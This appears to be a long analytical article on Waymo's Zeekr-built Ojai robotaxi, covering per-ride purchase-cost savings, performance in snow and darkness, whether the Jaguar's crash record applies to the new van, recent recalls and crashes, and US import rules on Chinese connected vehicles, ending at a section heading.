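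Waymo spent years developing the Ojai with Zeekr, and Newmobility.news suggests that abandoning the van and switching entirely to the Hyundai might cost more than paying the tariff. Waymo has already spent the development money, so that spending is not in itself a reason to keep buying vans. The better reason is that Waymo needs cars now and has hundreds of Ojais ready.

### What the saving means per ride

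A robotaxi's purchase price matters to the business mainly as part of the cost of each ride. Electrek reported in August 2026 that Waymo was providing about 500,000 paid rides a week and had roughly 3,700 Jaguars. Quartz had put the whole fleet at about 4,000 cars in May. Assuming a fleet of 3,870, between those two figures, each car averages about 129 paid rides a week.

Over an assumed life of five years, each car would provide 33,540 rides. The purchase price alone would come to $5.96 per ride for a $200,000 Jaguar and $3.73 for a $125,000 Ojai. The $75,000 difference in price works out to a saving of about $2.24 per ride.

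The saving per ride changes with how long the cars last and how busy they are:

| Rides per car per week | 3-year life | 5-year life | 8-year life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $4.81 | $2.88 | $1.80 |
| 129 | $3.73 | $2.24 | $1.40 |
| 200 | $2.40 | $1.44 | $0.90 |

A lower purchase price matters most when cars wear out quickly or sit idle. If Waymo keeps its cars busy for many years, the saving per ride falls below a dollar.

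The size of the fleet has a smaller effect. *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026) put it at 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles in October. If those cars still shared 500,000 weekly rides, each would provide 111 to 125 rides a week, and the saving would be $2.31 to $2.60 per ride. Ridership had probably grown by then too. Some cars are in depots or being tested at any time, so those in service must provide more rides than this average.

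All these figures assume that both cars last equally long. At the same weekly usage, a $125,000 Ojai would have to last a little over three years to match the purchase cost per ride of a $200,000 Jaguar that lasts five. The first Ojais have carried the public for only about six months, which is too short to show how well they wear. Waymo also can't expect to recover much by selling old cars, since few people would want a worn-out robotaxi fitted with sensors. However, the batteries will be used to store electricity for power grids in California and Texas, according to longform.social.

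The saving per ride shrinks in proportion to the saving on the car. If the difference in price is $28,550, as it would be with Morgan Stanley's equipment cost and the full tariff, Waymo saves 85 cents per ride over five years. If the Jaguar cost $150,000 and the Ojai costs $125,000, Waymo saves 75 cents. A $120,000 Jaguar, the bottom of longform.social's range, would be cheaper than the Ojai.

Morgan Stanley also estimated that Waymo's existing service costs about $1.43 per mile to operate, and forecast $0.99 to $1.08 for the new vehicles, partly because the Hyundai and Zeekr models cost less than the Jaguar (Zhitong Finance, 2025). The reduction is 35 to 44 cents per mile, or $1.75 to $2.20 on a five-mile ride. This is close to the $2.24 calculated above, but the two estimates are not independent if the bank assumed similar vehicle prices. The bank's forecast also covers the Hyundai, which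 avoids the tariff on Chinese cars.

### The costs that remain

A cheaper car does not lower depot rents or electricity prices. Waymo still needs people to clean and repair the cars, help them remotely and support passengers, and it has to insure the fleet and keep its maps up to date. Sacra's *Waymo vs. Tesla vs. Baidu* reports that Waymo pays a contractor, Moove, to handle vehicle operations, charging and maintenance.

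The Ojai's easier cleaning and maintenance could reduce some of these expenses, but Waymo gave no figures. An extra ten minutes of cleaning a day would cost the same for either car, regardless of its purchase price.

A saving of $2.24 per ride is roughly 13% to 17% of the average fare. The Next Web cited an estimate of $350 million for Waymo's annual revenue, which is about $13.50 per ride at 500,000 rides a week. If the estimate dates from February, when Waymo was providing about 400,000 rides a week, the average is nearer $17.

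It is hard to judge whether that is enough to make the service profitable, because Waymo keeps its costs secret. Longform.social wrote in June 2026 that a $20 ride may cost Waymo $50 to $100, citing independent estimates that it did not name. If those estimates are right, Waymo loses $30 to $80 per ride, and even a free car would not make the service profitable, because the Jaguar's whole purchase price comes to only about $6 per ride.

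Morgan Stanley's estimate of the operating cost is lower, at $1.43 per mile. At that rate, $50 would cover a 35-mile trip, much longer than most city taxi rides. The higher estimates may include research, engineers' salaries and the cost of opening new cities, which a cost per mile can leave out. If so, Waymo could make money on individual rides and still lose money as a company. A cheaper car would help in either case, but it wouldn't reduce research spending.

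How much Waymo uses its cars may matter as much as what it pays for them. Sacra points out that a human driver can go home when demand is low, while Waymo still pays for the car and its upkeep. Sacra estimated that to become fully profitable, Waymo would have to raise utilisation, the share of a car's capacity in productive use, from about 35% to 55%. Its cars would also have to drive fewer empty miles.

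If rides rose in proportion, each car would provide about 203 a week instead of 129. The purchase cost per ride of a $200,000 Jaguar would then fall by $2.17, from $5.96 to about $3.79. That is almost as much as Waymo would save per ride by replacing its existing Jaguars with Ojais at current usage.

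## Can the Ojai drive in snow and darkness?

A robotaxi earns nothing on days when snow keeps it in the depot, so the Ojai's value to Waymo depends partly on the weather it can handle. Darkness is the easier problem, since California's approval of the Ojai covers all hours and Waymo's Jaguars have carried passengers at night for years. There is much less evidence about snow. Waymo has tested its cars in snowy places, but snow didn't fall this season in Denver, its first city with a real winter, until 2 December 2026.

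### What Waymo claims

When Waymo announced public rides in May 2026, it wrote that the sixth-generation Driver would allow it to serve cities with "even snowier conditions". This promise is about which cities Waymo can serve, so a service that stopped for every storm and resumed after the roads were ploughed would still fulfil it.

Waymo made a stronger claim in *From the road* (2025), a post about the start of testing in Minneapolis. It wrote that the new system's cleaning equipment would help it "sustain fully autonomous operations in snow and ice", which means driving in those conditions without a person at the wheel.

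Waymo originally wrote, in August 2024, that its new sensors gave the car overlapping fields of view "up to 500 meters away, day and night", in a range of weather conditions. This is weaker than the claim that the Ojai can identify objects 500 metres away at night, because Waymo did not mention identifying anything. It also gave the distance for all the cameras, lidars and radars together, not for any one of them.

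Automotive Dive then reported that the system could identify objects up to 500 metres away in darkness or poor weather. In May 2026, The Next Web repeated the claim about darkness and linked it to the 17-megapixel camera, which Waymo had not done. The software may not recognise a pedestrian 500 metres away, especially on an unlit road, even if the field of view extends that far.

In 2020, Waymo had already claimed that the Jaguar's cameras could identify pedestrians and stop signs more than 500 metres away, though it did not mention night. It said the Jaguar's lidar had a range of over 300 metres. In February 2026, Waymo promised "greater distances" for the Ojai's lidar but gave no number, so the new lidar may or may not reach 500 metres.

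### Seeing at night

A rough calculation shows that detecting a pedestrian at 500 metres is demanding even in daylight. A 17-megapixel imager is about 5,000 pixels wide. If 13 cameras split the full circle equally, each lens covers 28 degrees, which gives about 180 pixels per degree. A person 1.7 metres tall spans a fifth of a degree at 500 metres, so they would appear about 35 pixels high, or about 16 with a 60-degree lens. Software could plausibly detect a pedestrian from so few pixels in good light.

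At night, those pixels may not receive enough light. Headlamp light falls with the square of the distance, so a pedestrian 500 metres away receives a hundredth of the light that reaches one at 50 metres. Street lamps help in a city, and traffic lights and other cars' tail lamps emit their own light, but a person in dark clothes beside an unlit freeway is hard to detect.

A camera can collect more light by keeping its shutter open longer, but then movement blurs the picture. At 65 mph a car travels almost a metre in a thirtieth of a second. High resolution makes the problem worse, because fitting more pixels on a chip of the same size makes each pixel smaller, so it catches less light.

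Waymo nevertheless says its new imager is a generation ahead of other car cameras in low-light sensitivity. It also says the imager has a wide dynamic range, meaning it can record very bright and very dark areas in the same picture, such as a person in deep shadow while an oncoming car's high beams shine into the lens. Waymo's chip also cleans up pictures taken in poor light.

Lidar matters more in the dark because it does not depend on outside light. Waymo wrote in 2020 that the Jaguar's lidar could identify objects on moonless nights. If the Ojai's lidar has at least the same range, it can detect an unlit pedestrian at 300 metres, even if the cameras cannot. That would be ample in a city, where a car at 25 mph takes 27 seconds to cover the distance, compared with about 10 seconds at 65 mph.

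### Falling snow

Snow takes away some of lidar's advantage. When a laser pulse hits a snowflake, some of the light returns to the sensor and can create a false point in the three-dimensional picture, as if a small object were in the air. Some of the light scatters in other directions, so less of it reaches the car or pedestrian beyond. The snow then weakens the reflection on its way back.

The losses build up quickly with distance. Suppose falling snow removes half the light every 100 metres. Because the light crosses the snow twice, the reflection from an object 100 metres away would be a quarter as strong as in clear air, and the reflection from 300 metres away would be one sixty-fourth as strong. A range measured on a clear night is therefore a poor guide to the range in a snowstorm.

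The false points are easier to deal with. A flake 5 metres from the sensor returns its echo after about 33 billionths of a second, while a car 100 metres away returns one after about 667 billionths. A lidar that records several echoes from the same pulse can keep the later one and discard the earlier. Software can also compare sweeps, because flakes move between them and a parked car doesn't. It is difficult to decide how much to discard, because the car may brake for snowflakes if the software removes too few points, and the software may discard real points, such as those from a child, if it removes too many.

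Waymo says it redesigned how the lidar illuminates a scene and processes the echoes, which helps the sensor "penetrate weather". The company did not explain the method or give the lidar's range in snow.

Cameras have trouble with falling snow for a similar reason. Flakes hide what is behind them, and at night they reflect the headlights back into the lens. The same reflection makes a human driver see less in a snowstorm after switching to high beams.

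The Ojai then depends more on its six radars, which snow affects much less. Older car radars could follow moving objects but were poor at detecting stationary ones. Waymo addressed this on the Jaguar with imaging radar, which has finer resolution and can detect objects that are barely moving or have stopped, such as cars stuck in the snow. But radar cannot read signs or traffic lights, so it can keep the van from hitting something but cannot complete the trip alone.

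### Ice and salt on the sensors

Falling snow obscures distant objects most, while a crust of ice on a sensor's cover can block its view completely. Cars also throw up slush and road salt, which dry into a film. A human driver can stop to scrape the windscreen, but a robotaxi may be on the road for many hours with nobody to clean it.

Waymo shaped the Ojai's sensor housings so that snow and ice would not collect on them. Heaters melt what does stick, and small wipers and washer fluid remove ice, grime and salt, Waymo spokesman Chris Bonelli told George. The equipment works automatically and, according to Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025), lets the car keep serving passengers without pulling over.

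Not every van necessarily has all of this equipment, since Waymo can fit different cleaning equipment for different climates. The new van that Waymo showed in Denver in September 2025 lacked the tiny wipers, but later versions going to Denver would have them, according to The Colorado Sun (2025). An Ojai that works well in Phoenix may therefore need different parts for a Colorado winter.

Lidar and radar can compensate for one dirty camera lens. But backup sensors protect best against faults that occur independently, such as a broken cable, and in a storm, ice can form on several kinds of sensor at once.

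Heating the sensors and cabin in cold weather also drains the battery, which performs worse at low temperatures. In October 2025, Waymo said it was still refining operations such as keeping the fleet clean and charged in freezing weather.

### Finding a lane under snow

Even a clean camera cannot see lane markings under snow. Waymo's detailed maps give it an advantage over a system that relies on those markings. If the map records where the lane lies relative to buildings, poles and other objects that stand above the snow, the car can use them to work out its position.

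Snow also changes the street. Ploughs leave banks along the kerb that narrow the road and may cover a parking lane. Other drivers follow the ruts left by earlier cars, which can cross the hidden lane markings. A robotaxi that kept strictly to its mapped lane could then end up beside an oncoming car following the ruts.

Waymo wrote that its system accounts for how other road users behave and adapts to blocked roads, detours and changing surfaces. The company listed snow piled along roadsides among the difficulties, but did not describe how the software chooses between the mapped lane and the path other cars are taking.

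### Stopping on snow and ice

The braking distance on a level road is roughly *v*² / (2*μg*), where *v* is speed, *g* is gravitational acceleration and *μ* is the coefficient of friction, a measure of grip. The table uses typical values of 0.7 for dry asphalt, 0.2 for packed snow and 0.1 for ice. It excludes the distance the car travels while reacting.

| Speed | Dry asphalt | Packed snow | Ice |
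|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 9 m | 32 m | 64 m |
| 45 mph | 29 m | 103 m | 206 m |
| 65 mph | 61 m | 215 m | 430 m |

At city speeds, a car can stop well within the range that Waymo gives for its sensors, even on ice. On an icy freeway, a car going 65 mph would need most of the 500 metres to stop, and falling snow could easily cut the sensors' range below that, so the only safe response is to slow down. Braking distance depends on the square of the speed, so a car going about 13 mph on packed snow, or about 9 mph on ice, can stop in the same distance as one going 25 mph on dry asphalt.

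Waymo says its software can distinguish snow, slush, ice and normal road surfaces. When the software detects less grip, it adjusts the car's speed, acceleration and braking.

Clear ice, the most treacherous surface, may also be the hardest to recognise because it looks much like water on asphalt. In Denver, it often forms in the dark. The Denver Gazette (2025) listed roads made slick by melted snow refreezing overnight among the city's winter hazards. If the camera system misclassifies ice as water, the car detects the ice only when a wheel begins to slip.

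Sharing information between cars could help. Waymo describes each vehicle as a mobile weather station that collects data for its own decisions and passes it to the rest of the fleet in the city. If one van slips on a bridge, the vans behind it can approach more slowly. The benefit grows with the number of cars, and Denver had few at first. *Waymo cars will land in Denver "soon"* (Chuang, 2026) reported in August 2026 that dozens of Ojais were carrying Waymo employees around the city. With so few, many streets would go unchecked for long periods while the roads were freezing.

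The Ojai has rear-wheel drive, so it has less traction than the four-wheel-drive Jaguar when pulling away on a snowy hill. This doesn't affect braking, since both cars brake with all four wheels. Tyres affect both pulling away and braking, but Waymo's account of winter driving concentrates on sensors and software and doesn't specify which tyres the cars use.

### How Waymo tested the system

By October 2025, Waymo had driven tens of thousands of miles in snow, mainly in upstate New York, Michigan's Upper Peninsula and California's Sierra Nevada. These are among the snowiest places in the country, and conditions ranged from light dustings to heavy snowfall.

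Waymo had by then driven over 100 million miles without a human driver, so "tens of thousands" of miles is less than a tenth of one percent of that. Westword (2025), a Denver newspaper, pointed out that Waymo's safety figures come mostly from warm, dry cities. A Waymo spokeswoman answered that the company had tested in more than 15 states, including snowy ones.

Waymo's miles in snow are enough to reveal common problems, such as a wiper that freezes, but too few to measure how often serious crashes happen. Even if Waymo had driven a full 100,000 miles in snow without a serious crash, the true rate could be as high as one every 33,000 miles, using the standard 95% confidence limit of three divided by the number of miles. A motorist who drives 12,000 miles a year would cover that distance in less than three years. Waymo also did not separate the sixth-generation system's miles from those of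 older cars, or disclose how many miles the cars drove with a person ready to take over.

Closed courses and simulation fill some of the gap. On a closed course, Waymo can make a car lose traction on ice repeatedly without endangering anyone. It has also tested its hardware in a snow chamber. In simulation, it can practise all year and try events too rare to wait for. For example, it has simulated a snow-covered Bourbon Street, modelled on the once-in-a-century snowfall in New Orleans in early 2025.

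Engineers can use simulation to train the software to respond when a van starts to slide. Simulation is less reliable for estimating how often the van will slide, because the estimate depends on how accurately they have modelled tyres, ice and the scattering of laser light. Driving in real snow tests those models, which is why the winter of 2025–26 in Denver mattered.

### Denver's missing winter

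Waymo brought its cars to Denver in September 2025, in time for a full winter of testing. The city had no measurable snow until 29 November, when 0.2 inches fell, according to the National Weather Service's *Denver Monthly Weather Summary* (2025). Denver received 13.4 inches of snow from September to February, compared with an average of 34.8. North Forty News' *Denver Records Lowest Early-Season Snowfall on Record* reported that this was the lowest total for those months since records began. The winter was also Colorado's warmest on record, according to the Colorado Climate Center's *Water Year 2026 In Review* (2026).

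Westword noted that the Ojais that arrived partway through the season had hardly any chance to drive in snow. Asked about this in Denver7's *Despite not-so-snowy winter, Waymo still steering toward 2026 Denver rollout*, Waymo said that its cars had driven in snow for years and that data collected that season in snowier cities would prepare the entire fleet.

This is a reasonable answer for the software, because ice is as slippery in Michigan as in Colorado and every car can use what one has learned. It is less convincing for local details, such as which Denver hills freeze first, where the ploughs leave their snow and how quickly the depot can clean salt-covered vans. Waymo could learn those only from a Denver winter, and it did not get a normal one.

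### When does the service stop?

Waymo opened its Denver service to its first public riders in September 2026, according to its announcement, *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (2026). Denver averages about 56 inches of snow a year, or 47 at the airport, while Nashville, previously the coldest city with a Waymo service, gets fewer than five. The Next Web's *Waymo opens driverless rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa* gave these figures and reported that Waymo did not say whether the cars would drive in snow.

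Waymo had earlier been more definite. While it was still mapping the city, the company was preparing to carry passengers during the winter months, according to a fact check by The Colorado Sun. That plan and the later silence are compatible if Waymo intends to operate through the winter but not during every snowfall.

Waymo says it has "clear guidelines" on when its vehicles operate in local conditions, but its account of winter driving does not include them, so passengers cannot look up how much snow or ice, or how little visibility, would stop the service. It also gives no failure rates, such as how often a sensor ices over despite its heater, how often a car misjudges the road surface or how many snowy trips end in an unplanned stop. Those rates would be far more useful for judging the Ojai than the total miles driven.

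By contrast, the European Union's approval rules require a manufacturer to define the conditions in which its automated system is designed to work, including any weather restrictions, and require the car to bring itself to a safe state when it reaches those limits. Waymo plans to offer rides in Munich in late 2027, so it will have to define its winter limits for a regulator there.

If the weather worsens during a trip, a Waymo car is supposed to stop safely, which the company has compared to a motorcyclist sheltering under an overpass. One van waiting at the kerb is a small nuisance, but a snowstorm affects the whole city at once, and dozens of stopped vans could block the ploughs and leave passengers waiting in the cold. Waymo had a similar problem in San Francisco when a blackout shut down traffic lights and scores of its cars stood idle in the streets.

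Waymo can avoid that by suspending the service before a storm arrives. It did so in the San Francisco Bay Area on 23 November 2026, ahead of bad weather over Thanksgiving, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). In May it paused service in five cities because its cars were driving into standing water. These pauses suggest that Waymo would also stop in Denver if the forecast were bad enough, but a rainstorm in California doesn't show how much snow that would take.

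Waymo did not have to make that decision in Denver during the autumn. Lockley (2026) reported in *Two West Waves Bring Heavy Snow to the Mountains* that the city usually has its first accumulating snow around 19 October but had none by the beginning of December. The snow on 2 December was a poor test of the Ojai, because Lockley expected the ground to be warm enough to limit accumulation. It is not clear whether Waymo changed its service that day.

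A more serious test was due on the night of Saturday 5 December. *Snowstorm Weather Forecast In Colorado* (Rhodes, 2026) reported a forecast of 5 to 8 inches of snow in Denver by the end of the weekend. Eight inches would be more than half of what the city received in the whole previous September-to-February season. The storm would also bring the first substantial snowfall since Waymo began carrying the public there.

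## Does the Jaguars' safety record apply to the Ojai?

Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but nearly all the evidence comes from the Jaguar, and almost none of it from driving in snow. Much of that record probably applies to the Ojai because the two cars share software, but they also share some of the software's faults.

### What Waymo measured

In September 2026, Waymo published an analysis of the 271.3 million miles its cars had driven without a human driver by the end of June. It covers five metropolitan areas: Phoenix (92 million miles), San Francisco (82 million), Los Angeles (67 million), Austin (21 million) and Atlanta (9 million). Waymo reported 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death (Carscoops, *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes*, 2026).

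Waymo counted its own crashes from the reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). For human drivers, it used police records and estimates of miles driven in the same counties, excluding freeways. It weighted the human data toward the districts where its cars drive most, because crashes are more common in dense parts of a city. Both sets of data include crashes regardless of fault.

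| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

Waymo's cars had about 182 injury crashes, rather than the roughly 1,023 expected at the human rate. They had about three crashes with serious injuries or deaths, rather than 58.

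Police never hear about roughly a third of injury crashes, so Waymo raised its injury-crash figure for human drivers to account for them. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, rather than 82%. Waymo also found an 82% reduction in crashes where an airbag deployed, with no such adjustment.

The human figures also include drunk drivers and people in old cars. A study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, which Waymo cites, accounted for the age of the cars by comparing Waymo's cars with recent models. It found that Waymo's cars had 90% fewer bodily injury claims.

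The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, did its own analysis of about 50 million driverless miles. That analysis, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, included only the crashes that a person would normally report to the police. The 64 such crashes in driverless operation were 68% fewer than human drivers would have had, according to Safe Home Alabama (2026). The percentage is lower than Waymo's, but it covers a different set of crashes, including some without injuries.

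### Why nearly all the miles are the Jaguars'

The analysis ends five months after driverless rides in the Ojai began, and Waymo still had only about 100 of the vans in May.

A rough calculation suggests that Ojais drove only a small share of the miles. Waymo's previous analysis covered just over 220 million miles through March, so the fleet added about 51 million in the next three months. Divided among roughly 4,000 cars, that is about 1,000 miles per car per week. If 100 Ojais had driven at this rate from the beginning of February to the end of June, they would have covered about 2.1 million miles, or 0.8% of the total. Even twice as many vans would have contributed less than 2%.

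Waymo does not publish separate results for each generation of the Driver. It says that splitting up the miles would make the results less certain, and that researchers often pool different versions of a safety technology. Pooling is reasonable for measuring Waymo's overall effect on road safety, but it provides almost no direct evidence about the Ojai, which drove less than 1% of the miles.

### Waymo's case for carrying the record over

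Waymo announced public rides in the Ojai under the title "Same Driver, new vehicle", and described the car's technology as an evolution of its "safety-proven" Driver. The types of crash that Waymo's cars avoid give some support to the idea that the Jaguars' safety record applies to the Ojai. If they crashed as often as human drivers, Waymo's cars would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but they had 15. This difference accounts for 46% of the total reduction in injury crashes. Software that obeys traffic lights, keeps to the speed limit and never gets distracted should avoid many of these crashes in any car.

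Waymo also relies on experience. In February 2026, it wrote that the sixth-generation Driver was the product of nearly 200 million driverless miles, and that it could adapt its AI to the sensors on each vehicle. If a Jaguar met a cyclist riding the wrong way out of an alley, engineers can recreate the scene in simulation and test how the Ojai would respond.

The third part of the case is a formal readiness review. Before releasing a new combination of hardware and software, Waymo tests it against criteria for the vehicle, its driving behaviour and the operation of the service, and sets out the evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the system poses no unreasonable risk. A new car needs this kind of review because crash statistics become available only after the car is on the road.

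Waymo argues that the crash record also supports its review process, because the company used that process to approve the Jaguar's software and the Jaguar then proved safer than human drivers. By this argument, the same process should work for the Ojai. The inference is reasonable, but it is weaker evidence than a measurement of the Ojai itself. Waymo decides whether its own car is ready, and its February announcement gave no test results that outsiders could use to check the decision.

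### What the new van changes

The Ojai has fewer cameras than the Jaguar and a redesigned lidar, so its software receives different data. This matters most when the car must detect someone early and brake hard. Waymo's cars had seven injury crashes with pedestrians, compared with the 93 expected at the human crash rate. That result depends on the sensors, brakes and tyres as well as the software, so it is less certain to carry over to the Ojai than behaviour such as stopping at red lights.

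The van's design matters too, because injury statistics depend on how badly collisions hurt people as well as how often they happen. A tall, boxy van strikes a pedestrian differently from a lower car, and its structure and airbags protect passengers differently. The Ojai could be better or worse than the Jaguar in either respect.

The record also omits some of the places where the Ojai will drive. Waymo acknowledges that neither its own figures nor those for human drivers include much driving in snow, which the Ojai will face in Denver. According to Quartz (2026), analysts have also pointed out that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped.

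### How many miles would the Ojai need?

Waymo might need only 2 million miles to show that the Ojai has fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 7.5 such crashes, and Jaguars about 1.3. If the Ojais had two or fewer, the difference from human drivers would be statistically significant at the usual 95% confidence level. If the Ojai is as safe as the Jaguar, there is about an 85% chance of a result that low.

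The number of miles Waymo would need depends on the city. It would need less than a million in San Francisco, where human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, and about 5 million in Phoenix, where they have 1.95.

Crashes with serious injuries are rarer, so the Ojais would have to drive about 18 million miles without one to show that they do better than human drivers.

It takes longer to find out whether the Ojai is less safe than the Jaguar, because both rates are low. If *a* is the Jaguar's crash rate per million miles and *b* is a higher rate for the Ojai, the number of miles needed, in millions, is roughly:

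*M* = ((1.96√*a* + 0.84√*b*) / (*b* − *a*))²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The formula assumes that crashes are independent, that both cars drive in the same conditions and that the Jaguar's rate is known exactly. The last column of the table is for 1,000 vans that each drive 1,000 miles a week.

| What Waymo wants to find out | Ojai miles needed | Time for 1,000 vans |
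|---|---|---|
| Does it have fewer injury crashes than human drivers? | 2 million | 2 weeks |
| Does it have fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers? | 18 million | 18 weeks |
| Is its injury-crash rate double the Jaguar's? | 15 million | 15 weeks |
| Is its injury-crash rate 50% higher than the Jaguar's? | 53 million | 1 year |
| Is its injury-crash rate 25% higher than the Jaguar's? | 200 million | 4 years |
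| Is its serious-injury rate double the Jaguar's? | 900 million | 17 years |

If the Ojai is safer than human drivers, Waymo could therefore establish that fairly soon. But the van could be moderately less safe than the Jaguar for years before the difference showed up in the crash figures. Detecting even a doubling of the serious-injury rate would take more than three times the miles in Waymo's entire record.

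### Driving into floodwater

The failures of spring 2026 are more immediate evidence of what the two cars share. On 20 April, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road in San Antonio. It detected the water and slowed down, but still drove in. Nobody was hurt, according to The Next Web (2026).

Waymo restricted its service the same day, using weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads that might flood. Four days later its safety board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles, all owned by Waymo. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the restrictions as an interim remedy while Waymo developed a permanent one.

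The restrictions were not enough to prevent the flood-related pauses in five cities in May.

The recall covers both the fifth- and sixth-generation Drivers, and NHTSA named both in its letter acknowledging the recall. This means Waymo considered the Ojai to have the same defect. It does not show that an Ojai had driven into a flood, because Waymo selected the vehicles by their software and their ability to drive without a person.

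In San Antonio, the car had detected the water but kept going, so better sensors alone would not have prevented the incident.

### Freeway construction zones

Waymo's cars were also driving into roadworks. On 11 April one car in Phoenix passed signs closing a freeway ramp and entered a construction zone, and on 19 April there were five more such incidents. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars recognised and responded to closures.

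On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. Waymo attributed this to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day and began to resume it on 25 June.

The resulting recall covered 3,871 vehicles, all with the fifth-generation Driver. Waymo updated the software to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered a zone.

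The recall did not cover the Ojai because the car could not yet drive on freeways by itself. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said the systems outside the recall were "not capable of driverless freeway operation". The exemption is therefore not evidence that the Ojai's sixth-generation system had fixed the problem with freeway roadworks.

The recall documents give no evidence that the sixth-generation Driver fixes these faults. It had the flooding defect, and the documents do not show whether it avoids the construction defect. Waymo wrote that all its vehicles capable of driverless operation had received the construction update by 29 June, which may include the Ojais. If so, the improvement came from a software update that both generations received, not from the new hardware.

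### Did an earlier software fix work?

A software update does not always fix a problem. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because cars that had stopped for a school bus could start moving again while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out, as the company explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the fix had worked. Most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

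Waymo had installed that fix three months before the Ojai began driverless service, so the original fault arose with the Jaguars. But if the Ojai uses the same software to decide when to pass a bus, it may have the same fault and the same inadequate fix.

Another federal investigation began after a Waymo car struck and injured a child near an elementary school in January 2026. NHTSA limited the investigation to the older, fifth-generation Driver, and the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, confirmed that the car was using that system.

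### The Ojai's own crashes

Federal and California records from October 2025 to September 2026 include at least 15 crashes involving Ojais. The true number may be higher, and NHTSA warns in its *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* that the companies' reports may be incomplete or unverified.

The Driver was in control in six of the 15 crashes, and in all six the Ojai was stationary or slowing down. In one, in Los Angeles in June, a pickup truck failed to stop at a stop sign and hit a driverless Ojai (Platform Aeronaut, *NHTSA SGO crash report*, 2026). In another that month, a reversing van struck a driverless Ojai waiting at a red light (Platform Aeronaut). Neither crash caused a reported injury. A scooter rider who ran into the back of a stationary Ojai with a test driver aboard reported moderate injuries (Platform Aeronaut).

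In at least eight other crashes, a test driver was in control. The largest involved six vehicles in Los Angeles on 25 January 2026, and the California DMV report lists major damage. According to Platform Aeronaut, a federal report that appears to describe the same crash confirms that the test driver was driving the van manually.

The software may still have contributed to these crashes. In at least five of the eight, the Ojai had been driving itself shortly before the test driver took over. In New Orleans in September, for example, an Ojai was steering around debris on a narrow, damaged street when the test driver took control and hit a fire hydrant, according to The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Zeekr Rt) was involved in a crash*. The driver may have been correcting a software mistake, or the mistake may have been the driver's. The official entry records only that the system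 was not engaged at impact.

One report filed in February lists a Zeekr van with the fifth-generation Driver, according to Platform Aeronaut. A search for the Ojai's crashes by generation alone could miss reports like this, so it helps to search by vehicle model as well.

The most serious of the 15 crashes happened in Las Vegas in July. An SUV hit an Ojai from behind as it slowed for a stop sign, struck a utility pole and then hit the Ojai again. The SUV's driver went to hospital with serious injuries, according to The Machine Record. Waymo's method counts crashes regardless of fault, so it would include this one if the police also classified the injuries as serious. The September analysis doesn't include the crash because it ends in June and leaves out Las Vegas. Human drivers in Waymo's five areas have about one serious-injury crash every 4.8 million miles, but nobody outside Waymo can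 calculate the Ojai's rate because the company publishes its mileage by city, not by vehicle.

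## Can Waymo keep importing a car built in China?

Waymo can probably keep importing the Ojai under the current federal rule, because the company says Zeekr ships the vans without the technology that the rule restricts. But a bill that members of both parties and both houses of Congress agreed on in early December 2026 would ban the imports from 1 January 2027.

### What the connected vehicle rule bans

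The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the connected vehicle rule in January 2025. The bureau is concerned that Chinese and Russian law requires companies to cooperate with state intelligence services. According to its *Connected Vehicles*, a carmaker or parts supplier might therefore have to hand over sensitive data or give its government remote access to American cars.

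The rule restricts connectivity and automated driving in passenger vehicles that weigh less than 10,001 pounds. Connectivity hardware includes cellular modems, Wi-Fi and Bluetooth modules, satellite equipment, external antennas and the programmable chips that directly run them. Brackets, plastics and simple electronics such as diodes do not count. For automated driving, the rule restricts only the software that lets a car operate without a driver, so a Chinese lidar does not in itself violate it.

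For software, the rule covers only programs on a car's main processors that directly run its connectivity or automated driving. It excludes firmware (software written to control one particular piece of hardware) and most open-source software. It also exempts software components that existed before 17 March 2026, as long as no company under Chinese or Russian control has altered or maintained them since.

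The bans start at different times:

| What the rule bans | Start |
|---|---|
| Sales of connected vehicles by companies linked to China or Russia | Model year 2027 |
| Sales, and imports for sale, of connected vehicles with Chinese or Russian connectivity or driving software | Model year 2027 |
| Imports of Chinese or Russian connectivity hardware | Model year 2030, or 1 January 2029 for parts without a model year |

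The sales ban extends to firms outside China that Chinese companies own and control, and it applies even to cars made in the United States, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Finalizes Rule to Secure Connected Vehicle Supply Chains* (2025).

The ban has affected Polestar, a Swedish electric-car brand in the same Geely group as Zeekr. In mid-2026, Polestar said the Trump administration had forced it to stop selling cars in the United States from model year 2027, according to The Standard's *Senate committee to vote on bill to tighten US ban*.

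Importers and manufacturers of completed connected vehicles must declare to the bureau each year that they comply. Some low-risk transactions have a general authorisation, which a company can use without notifying the bureau. A company can apply for a specific authorisation for a transaction that the rule would otherwise ban. If it is unsure whether a ban applies, it can ask the bureau for an advisory opinion on that transaction.

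### Does the rule cover the Ojai?

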